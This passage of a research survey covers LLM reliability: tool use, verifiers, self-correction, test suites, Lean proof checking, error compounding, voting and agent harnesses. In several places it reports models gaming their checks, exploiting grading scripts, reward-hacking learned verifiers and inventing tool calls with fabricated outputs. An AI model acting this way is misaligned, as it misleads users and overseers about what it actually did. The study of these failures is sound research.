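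So a search by program can be a legitimate part of a proof, but Gemini's solution lacked the limit on n. Leaving this out is a serious fault if the question asks for a proof, but less clearly so if someone only wants the answer. That person may well prefer a more accurate model whose program they can rerun to a less accurate one that writes fuller derivations. But a search that stops too early can miss a solution, and the final answer will look just as complete, so the model should at least state where the search stopped.

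Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried to get GPT-4.1 to reason more fully while using Python. When they told it to treat the code's results only as hints, GPT-5 judged its reasoning to be better, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training it on pairs of better and worse solutions instead raised accuracy slightly, from 27.0% to 27.6%, and GPT-5 preferred the trained model's solutions to the original tool-using model's in 58.2% of comparisons.

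### Wrong tools and invented tools

All of this assumes that the model calls the right tool correctly. With a large collection of tools, it may not find the right one. *ToolLibGen* (2025) gives the example of two functions named "get_root", one for quadratic equations and one for trigonometric equations. Merging overlapping functions into a smaller library improved results by roughly 5% to 10% on the questions the tools came from and by more than 3% on new ones.

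A model can also choose the right tool but misuse it. It may supply the wrong values, as in many of the failures that Chen and colleagues examined. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes models that write calls in a broken format, or that calculate a value without printing it, so the tool returns nothing.

Models sometimes invent tools. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tool that each request needed. In one test the model had no tools. It might make up a clock function, and the time it returned, when asked for the current time in a village. In the other test it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B invented or misused a tool before and after reinforcement learning on tool tasks. The task score measures how well it used tools that it did have.

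| Training | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Tool use with reasoning before each call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Training on school mathematics, without any tools, also increased the number of invented tools. Yin and colleagues conclude that the problem is more closely linked to learning to reason than to reinforcement learning in general. The table supports this, but the model that reasoned also learned the task much better, so it may simply have become more inclined to use tools. Switching reasoning on in Qwen3-32B had a much smaller effect and raised the two rates from 5.1% to 8.8% and from 46.6% to 50.7%. The study used small open models and one-step requests, so the rates may be very different for leading commercial agents.

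Telling the model not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide lowered the rate with no tools only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest refusals lowered the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered the task score from 0.45 to 0.34. A simpler safeguard for readers is an interface that displays tool calls from the records of the program that carries them out. An invented call would have no record, so readers could tell that it never happened.

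### Using code well

Running code more often doesn't necessarily make answers more accurate. Lin and Xu trained a version of their model to call Python earlier. Its first call came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and it ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy hardly changed. *Beyond Accuracy* finds that models often work out an answer in their reasoning and use the tool only to confirm it, which adds computation.

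How a model responds to the results may matter more. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models on symbolic problems. Qwen3-8B scored 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama3.1-8B 10.3%. Qwen3-8B more often checked intermediate results and worked backward from the goal. It also abandoned failed attempts in 44% of its responses, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7% for Llama3.1-8B. All three regularly broke problems into parts, so planning alone didn't distinguish the strongest model from the other two.

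These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also tested whether teaching the habits would help. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 add the habits to training examples, then trained three models with and without the additions. After reinforcement learning, the additions raised the average score on three mathematics tests from 44.7% to 49.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.6% to 52.8% for its coding version, but lowered it from 74.0% to 65.6% for Qwen3-8B.

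Qwen3-8B already checked its results and worked backward in at least 96% of its responses, so it had little to gain from more examples. The researchers suspect that the new training made its answers too short and reduced its use of words such as "wait" and "check", which often appear when a model changes its approach. When they repeated the first stage of training on the base version of Qwen3-8B, which lacked the later training, the same additions improved its average by about 7%.

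## Which checks on an answer can be trusted?

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right ones. If it also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, it accepts 76 right answers and eight wrong ones, so 90.5% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts only 5% of the wrong ones, it accepts one wrong answer, and 98.7% of the accepted answers are right.

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it passes, and it largely determines how likely a passed answer is to be right. Rejecting right answers does less damage. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a verifier that passes only 60% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones passes 48 right answers and one wrong one. About 98% of the passed answers are then right, though the user has to replace more rejected answers. Passed answers are less reliable on harder tasks, where fewer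 answers are right before checking. If only 20 of the 100 were right, a verifier that passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would pass 19 right answers and 32 wrong ones. With a false acceptance rate of 5%, it would pass the same 19 right answers but only four wrong ones.

A check tends to accept fewer wrong answers when it depends less on the judgement that produced the answer. But even a fully independent check only compares the answer with someone's specification, which can be wrong.

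### Asking the model to check itself

The least independent check is to have a model review its own answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer and answer again, without outside information. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
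|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 and Llama-2 answered only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4's drop from 82.0% to 80.0% is a difference of four questions. The large drops are harder to attribute to chance. The models could not determine whether their first answer was right, and asking them to look for problems seems to have made them more likely to change it.

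Some earlier experiments reported gains from self-correction because they used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. With the key, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions, since it kept every right answer and got another try at each wrong one. Another reported gain came from a poor first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions for a writing task into that prompt, the model scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

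*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. Correction worked when models had reliable outside feedback or extensive training in correcting answers.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) shows that outside feedback can improve a model's answers. The model answers a question, searches Google for evidence, writes a critique and revises the answer. On a set of ambiguous search questions, this raised ChatGPT's score from 51.8% to 62.0%. When the model had to make up the evidence itself, it scored 55.2%. Some of the gain comes from having search results, which the model could have used for its first answer. But the critique also helped when the first answer already came from ReAct, the loop of reasoning and searching,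 raising the score from 52.0% to 60.4%.

A code interpreter, which reports crashes and odd results but not wrong equations, gave weaker feedback. On school mathematics, the accuracy of ChatGPT's programs rose from 72.5% to 78.2% after revision with the interpreter's results, and to 77.0% after revision without them.

Reasoning models already do much of this checking while they write. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases don't prove that any checking took place, as the experiments on decorative steps showed. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives better evidence, from traces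 in which a model abandoned a wrong path and reached the right answer. Ordinary models mostly turned back after an explicit contradiction or a failed check, while reasoning models also turned back when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

A separate review can still help newer models if wrong answers are easy to recognise. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles that required choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions held. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. A second pass raised accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

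On harder-to-check questions, the same models introduced about as many errors as they fixed. In a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so it abandoned more than a third of the answers it had right. On expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about one point by correcting 10.6% of its answers and getting 9.3% newly wrong. Stav and colleagues did not compare the second pass with giving the model more attempts, so some of the gains may come from extra computation rather than checking.

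### Asking another model

A different model is less likely to share the mistakes of the model that wrote the answer. Lu and colleagues had open models judge solutions to problems in nine sets, from Sudoku to social science. They measured each pairing of solver and verifier by its verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the opening example, the lax verifier's gain is 10.5 points and the strict one's is 18.7.

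Models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging those of other model families. Better problem-solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers and those of models in the same family. Across families, verifiers accepted wrong answers more often when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. It is therefore better to choose a verifier that is both strong and different from the solver than to choose on accuracy alone.

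False acceptance rates vary widely between verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checks that developers use as rewards in training. The table applies the error rates of each of three mathematics verifiers from the survey to a model that is right 80% of the time.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Share of passed answers that are right |
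|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare the answer with a key | 0% | 10.4% | 100% |
| A language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 90.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions | 2.0% | 39.2% | 99.2% |

The rules need an answer key, so they can't check answers to new questions. AceMath's figures come from a different test, in which researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting other solutions. Such errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

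A verifier may also accept a larger share of wrong answers as the solver improves. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), who found that the share of wrong answers one judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models it judged got stronger. If the verifier in the opening example accepted 83% of wrong answers, a pass would raise the chance that an answer is right only from 80% to 82%.

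Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges each accepted 20% of wrong answers and their errors were independent, only 0.8% of wrong answers would get past all three. But Kohli (2026) estimates that nine leading models together are worth about two independent votes.

Developers can also train a verifier to check the steps of a solution as well as its final result. Outcome supervision trains the verifier on labels that mark whole solutions as right or wrong, while process supervision trains it on a label for every step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained verifiers on identical solutions with each kind of label, and process supervision produced better verifiers at every amount of data. One reason is that grading with an answer key also marks solutions as right when they reach the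 right number through faulty reasoning. This explains only part of the difference, because process supervision still did better when the labels for whole solutions came from a large verifier instead of the answer key.

Paying people to label reasoning steps is expensive. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this cost by training a verifier to write out its checks and rewarding it only when its overall verdict is correct. This training also made the verifier better at checking individual steps.

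Any learned verifier becomes less trustworthy once another model trains against it. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) warns that models can exploit quirks in a step-by-step verifier without reasoning any better. Gupta and Joshi report that a small model's score on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when such a verifier was used as its reward. Their survey also reports that some judges approve a response that contains only a colon. In one training run with a judge that favored stock openings, 94% of the model's outputs were reduced to the words "Thought Process:".

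A language model acting as a judge can pick the better of several attempts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored pairs of attempts at computer tasks on a 20-level scale. The method averaged all the levels, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of taking the most likely score. This eliminated ties, which had affected 27% of comparisons with an ordinary judge. With three separate criteria, the verifier ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 78.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

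On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 83.1% of single attempts. Using the verifier to choose among five attempts raised this to 86.5%, while a perfect chooser would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, the verifier chose among attempts by three models and reached 78.2%, only 1.4 points better than always using the best single model.

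### Deciding when to pay for a stronger check

A model's verdict on an answer is cheap but unreliable, so a system can use it to decide which answers need checking by a person or an expensive test. Suppose this stronger check costs €1, passing a wrong answer costs €20, rejecting a right one costs €5, and the model gives a probability w that the answer is right. Passing the answer then costs €20(1 − w) on average, and rejecting it costs €5w. The cheapest policy is to pass answers with w above 0.95, reject those with w below 0.2 and send the rest to the stronger check.

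*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule can beat the best one with two such thresholds, provided the probabilities are accurate. The paper also gives a method that adjusts the thresholds as results come in. The method sends a few confident cases to the strong check at random, because wrong answers that skipped that check would otherwise go undetected.

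Using a strong check on every move solved 44.2% of small Sudoku puzzles, with 5.32 checks per puzzle. The selective method solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and the weak check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak check's scores were less decisive, cutting strong checks from 2.8 to 2 per problem lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 60%. The method controls error rates only on average, so it could still accept too many wrong answers on one type of question.

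### Code that passes its tests

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. This check is far more independent than another model's opinion, but passing shows only that the program gives the expected results on those inputs. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year will pass tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024, but it will wrongly treat 2100 as a leap year.

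Tests that cover too few cases let many faulty programs pass. In work that Gupta and Joshi cite, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave HumanEval, a popular set of programming tasks, 80 times as many tests, and models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. Zhang (2026) found that, of the programs rejected by extended tests for another set of tasks, MBPP, 15.3% passed the original tests. Only about half of the programs in that 15.3% were faulty on inspection.

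Rajan (2026) used an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in the tests for a sample of SWE-Bench Verified tasks. On 28.5% of these tasks, it found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Having a language model write extra tests did not easily fix this, because 61.9% of the extra tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

Models also exploit such gaps without an attacker's help. Helff and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark that requires a general rule behind some labelled examples but checks only whether the resulting labels are correct. One model listed the label for each example instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models as agents and found that they exploited the grading scripts in 0% to 22.3% of cases, depending on the model. Securing the scripts cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success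 on the tasks.

The harm a flawed test does in training depends on whether the model can trigger the flaw. Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted a flaw in an arithmetic checker so that it accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a sound checker. Random errors can be much less harmful. When Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, a Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards, though a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In Zhang's experiment, the thin MBPP tests inflated the training score but did not change accuracy on other tasks.

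People accepting code face the greatest risk when the agent that wrote it can also see or edit the tests. A pass is more informative when there are some tests the agent can't see or edit.

### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker covers every case, which no list of test inputs can do. In Lean, the most widely used checker in this work, a person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference, regardless of how plausible the proof reads. Suppose a proof uses the fact that if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c. The kernel accepts the step only if the proof also establishes that a divides b and that b divides c, with the same b. Those two claims need proofs of their own, and so on down to a few axioms.

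False acceptance is therefore very rare, though the software around the kernel can let a faulty proof through. For instance, a proof might add the desired result as an axiom. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that reported success for proofs the kernel had never properly checked. At least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed because of this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and users can list the axioms that any theorem depends on.

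Lean's kernel does not check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0. The rule (a − b) + b = a therefore fails for a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side is 3. *ProofVMM* (2026) lists such default values among the errors found in its audit of Lean proofs. The audit also covers a submission with 21 valid, checked theorems that did nothing to prove its main target.

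Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal problems from five benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. Many of these may be harmless or repeated across versions, but in 398 cases a program could confirm a fault, such as a false theorem or conditions that nothing can satisfy. One problem concerned the smallest period of a repeating sequence and required that no smaller number be a period. The formal definition always counted zero as a period, so no sequence met the conditions. This made the theorem trivially true, and a model could prove it without doing any of the intended mathematics.

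One way to look for errors in the statements of a formal proof is to try to prove something from them that shouldn't be provable. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) presents a formal proof in geometry that takes some published results as given. The researchers had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours on the code, trying to prove something stronger than they thought possible or to refute one of the published results. This exposed a published statement that was false and a formal statement that didn't match its source. The researchers then read the main statements themselves and spot-checked the rest.

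### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, a machine-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis prompted a public argument about the difference between a sound proof and a proof of the right statement. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November as 175,187 files with no accompanying paper. A critic, Nielsen, found that a geometric condition used in the proof was defined as "True", and concluded that the archive proved only a tautology.

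In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) rebuilt the archive from source without errors in 52 hours on 20 processor cores. The final theorem depends on the three standard axioms of Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean jointly reported that Lean's kernel and independent checkers had also accepted an exported copy of the proof.

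People had much less to read, since the statement takes only a few lines. It comes from Mathlib, not from the archive, and is the claim that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known exceptions at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Schiller wrote it out again in full, and Lean accepted the archive's proof of that version too. He also searched all the files for commands that could bypass the kernel, read the matches, and found that none did. He did not try to work out the mathematical idea behind the proof.

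Schiller confirmed that the trivial condition is among the roughly 1.5 million definitions and theorems on which the result depends, but it is inside the proof, where it does no harm. A proof that 2 + 3 = 5 stays valid if it also includes the fact that "True" is true. In the faulty benchmark problem, the empty condition was part of the statement, so it changed what the theorem was about. To decide whether to believe a checked theorem, readers should therefore focus on the statement and the definitions it uses, though reading the proof is still the way to learn why the theorem holds.

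### Questions without a strong check

Tests and proof checkers work because someone can specify in advance what counts as a correct answer, and a program can check whether an answer meets that standard. For many questions, one or both of these conditions don't hold.

For factual questions, Lu and colleagues found that a verifier needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered, so using a second model to check the answer adds little. A document can confirm an answer if one exists and someone checks that it supports the claim. Little-known facts may have no such document, and a forecast has none until the event has happened.

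Developers often have a model score medical advice or essays against a rubric, which lists what a good answer should do. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) that trained a model on such scores. With a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited points that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge avoided this, but judges who compared the answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric had left out much of what made an answer good, and a more accurate judge could not make up for that.

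Often only part of an answer can be checked reliably. In the heater example, the calculator and the tariff page can confirm the saving, but not whether it is worth the trouble.

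## What happens to reliability over long tasks and repeated runs?

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time, if its errors are independent. Agents correct some of their errors, but other errors make further ones more likely. Newer models can complete much longer tasks than older ones, but they still often succeed on one run and fail on the next run of the same task.

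### How errors add up

If every step has the same chance p of being right, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of getting t steps right is pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the longest task that a model can finish with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance of finishing a task of about 693. A gain that looks negligible on a test of short questions can therefore make a model useful for much longer tasks.

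The researchers then tested how real models depart from this formula. They gave each model a list that paired common words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, so the task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. But when they answered without reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

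Part of the reason was that errors led to more errors. Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The largest models were almost always right after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn to continue a text in the likeliest way, and a text full of mistakes makes another mistake likelier. (On HalluHard, too, wrong references from a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation.)

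Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or removing their earlier reasoning traces from the context window may have helped. Showing an ordinary model only its most recent turns also helped. Telling models to recheck the total each time had mixed results, partly because the rechecking filled the context window.

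Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5's result means about one error in 10,000 steps.

The formula also assumes that every error is fatal, which is often untrue of agents. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search the logs of 1,634 agent runs. On two scientific benchmarks, almost every run had at least one failed tool call, even when the agent completed the task. Agents that fixed an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Errors may be easier to fix on easier tasks, so these figures don't show how much the fixes themselves helped. In principle, though, if an agent with 99% accuracy per step fixes nine in ten of its errors, its chance of getting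 through 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

### Voting, and why shared errors spoil it

Another way to remove errors is to have a model try several times and take a vote. Self-consistency samples many reasoning traces for the same question and keeps the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), voting over 40 traces improved arithmetic for all four models tested. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B scored 56.5% on GSM8K with one trace and 74.4% with 40.

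Voting can pick the right answer even when most traces are wrong. If 30% of traces reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the right answer will still usually be the most common. But voting lowers accuracy when the traces favour one wrong answer. If a model is right on 40% of tries and gives the same wrong answer on the other 60%, a majority vote of three is right only 35% of the time. For any single question, more traces raise accuracy only if the right answer is the most common one, although the guide describes accuracy as always rising.

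Taking a majority vote among several tries at each step can make a long task much more reliable. If each try is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, at least two of three tries are right 99.97% of the time. Over 100 steps, this raises the chance of an error-free run from 37% to about 97%.

This gain depends heavily on errors being independent. Suppose each try is still 99% accurate overall, but on some steps all three make the same mistake.

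| Share of each try's errors that all three tries make | Chance of getting 100 steps right |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| A tenth | 88% |
| Half | 60% |
| All | 37% |

More tries barely help. If half of the errors are shared, even an unlimited number would raise the chance only to 61%. Using different models may not solve the problem either, because nine leading models together are worth an estimated total of about two independent votes.

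Voting also can't replace working through a problem in order. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3-12B as many tokens for separate direct answers as it would have used for written steps. Voting among those answers improved its running totals only slightly, much less than written steps did. This fits the serial-computation explanation, because no direct answer can build on the work in another.

### A million steps without an error

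*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting at each step to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. In the Apple experiments, reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

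MAKER calls the model separately for every move. The model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format. It keeps sampling until one reply has k more votes than any other, then passes the resulting position to the next call.

If each valid reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that the right reply wins is

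1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

A model that makes one error per thousand replies would have practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row without voting. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes would raise the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and their system made every move correctly.

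Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to plan. The current position holds everything needed for the next move, so each call could start without a history of earlier mistakes. The strategy allows only one right move at each step, so ordinary software could count votes by matching identical replies. Because the researchers knew the right moves, they could measure the error rate on a sample of steps before paying for the full run.

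The errors were also mostly independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. The full run had exceptions, including one step that took 18 rounds of voting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Discarding long or badly formatted replies reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

Few practical tasks have all these features. A programmer can fix a bug in many ways, so two good attempts may not match, and nobody can list the steps in advance. Giving each call more moves to make doesn't solve this, because longer sequences quickly become less likely to match and the cost grows exponentially. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version of the method in which models also split up the task. They accept that a short program could solve the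 puzzle, which they use only to test whether a model can carry out a known plan.

### The same task, run again

An agent that can finish a task may not do so every time. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of its attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25% of the tasks. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, that 25% would have been about 2%. Its failures were therefore concentrated on certain tasks, and it completed others reliably.

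*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^k by the single-attempt success rate. A score of 1 means that a model which completes a task once completes it every time. Applying this to GPT-4o's figures gives 0.41 over eight attempts. On the 507 business tasks described earlier, the same calculation over 20 attempts gives widely different scores: 0.71 for Claude Opus 5, 0.31 for Kimi-K3 and 0.21 for Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-4o's score isn't directly comparable with these because the tasks and numbers of attempts differ.

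τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, lets the simulated customer use tools too, as a caller to technical support might. *MUA-RL* (2025) counts 114 such telecom tasks. A third version adds banking and spoken conversations. Researchers also corrected the original τ-bench, because 24 of its 50 airline tasks had errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions.

Rabanser and colleagues ran agents five times on each of the 26 sound airline tasks and each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They turned off random token choice where the model allowed it. Results still varied from run to run, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger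 models can find more ways to attempt a task.

Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. Recent models stated confidence levels closer to their actual success rates than earlier models did. On GAIA, however, their stated confidence was no better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest models it was worse.

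Over the two years of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. The scoring explains part of this gap. When a model goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its consistency score, (2p − 1)² for a success rate p, falls from 1 to 0, although its users are better off. Consistency on this measure makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score. Another two ninths measure how well models handle tool faults and changed data formats, where most models were already near the maximum. For someone who needs the task done, pass^k is more informative because it never falls when a model's success rate on a task rises. But the scoring doesn't explain why rewording a request still affects results, or why stated confidence predicts failure poorly on GAIA.

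### The same model in a different program

Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness (the program that runs the agent's loop) per benchmark, but changing the harness can greatly affect results. The table shows how Claude Opus 4.5 did on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research from its code. The figures come from the leaderboard's pages for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding agent.

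| Harness | Accuracy | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose agent | 33.3% | $127 |
| CORE-Agent, built for this benchmark | 42.2% | $169 |
| Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |

After correcting some grading errors, the leaderboard's organisers declared the benchmark solved.

Yet METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no such advantage for Claude Code with the same model. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Code beat a simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples. OpenAI's Codex harness, running GPT-5, beat METR's Triframe in only 14.5%. These products may have been at a disadvantage because they are built for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work with an offer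 to the user, although no user was present.

The two results are compatible if a poor harness lowers performance more than a good one raises it. Claude Code may have looked strong on CORE-Bench because the alternatives were weak, while METR compared it with a loop that already worked well. Kapoor and colleagues found direct evidence that agents' environments limit their performance. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

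Most comparisons also ignore the variation between runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses, then repeated the runs unchanged. Swapping the harness changed the outcome of about as many tasks as running the same harness again. No harness was best for every model, but a few pairings of model and harness stood out. OpenCode, one of the harnesses, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

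This result suggests caution about *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026), in which a Qwen model solved almost the same number of software issues in two harnesses, but in each solved dozens that it missed in the other. Running the model twice in the same harness might have produced much the same pattern. Chance is less likely to explain all of the variation on SWE-bench Verified, where changing the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

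Token use can vary much more than accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three scaffolds with two models on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most eight points, but tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data and found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than the choice of model did. However, most of those scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so their effects are hard to separate from the benchmark's.

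### When extra structure is worth its tokens

Planning, checking and revising all use tokens that could have gone to the answer. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, measured this trade-off with GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 questions about financial reports. One system retrieved evidence and answered in a single call. The other planned its searches, wrote an answer and ran a program to check the citations, arithmetic and units. With a larger budget, it could also try again or repair a rejected answer. The researchers set 14 token budgets, counting each input token as about a sixth of an output token because input tokens cost less.

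| Token budget | Single call | Planning and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

At 1,000 tokens, the plan left no room for an answer. From 1,500 tokens upwards, the structured system stayed three to five points ahead.

The comparison favours planning and checking at high token budgets, because the single call could write at most 256 tokens whatever its budget. With a larger budget, the model could read more evidence in that call, but it could not reason for longer or make further attempts. The study therefore shows that planning and checking can beat one short answer, but not that they are the best use of 42,000 tokens. A fairer comparison would use the same number of tokens for a longer reasoning trace or for a vote among several answers.

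### Will better models need less around them?

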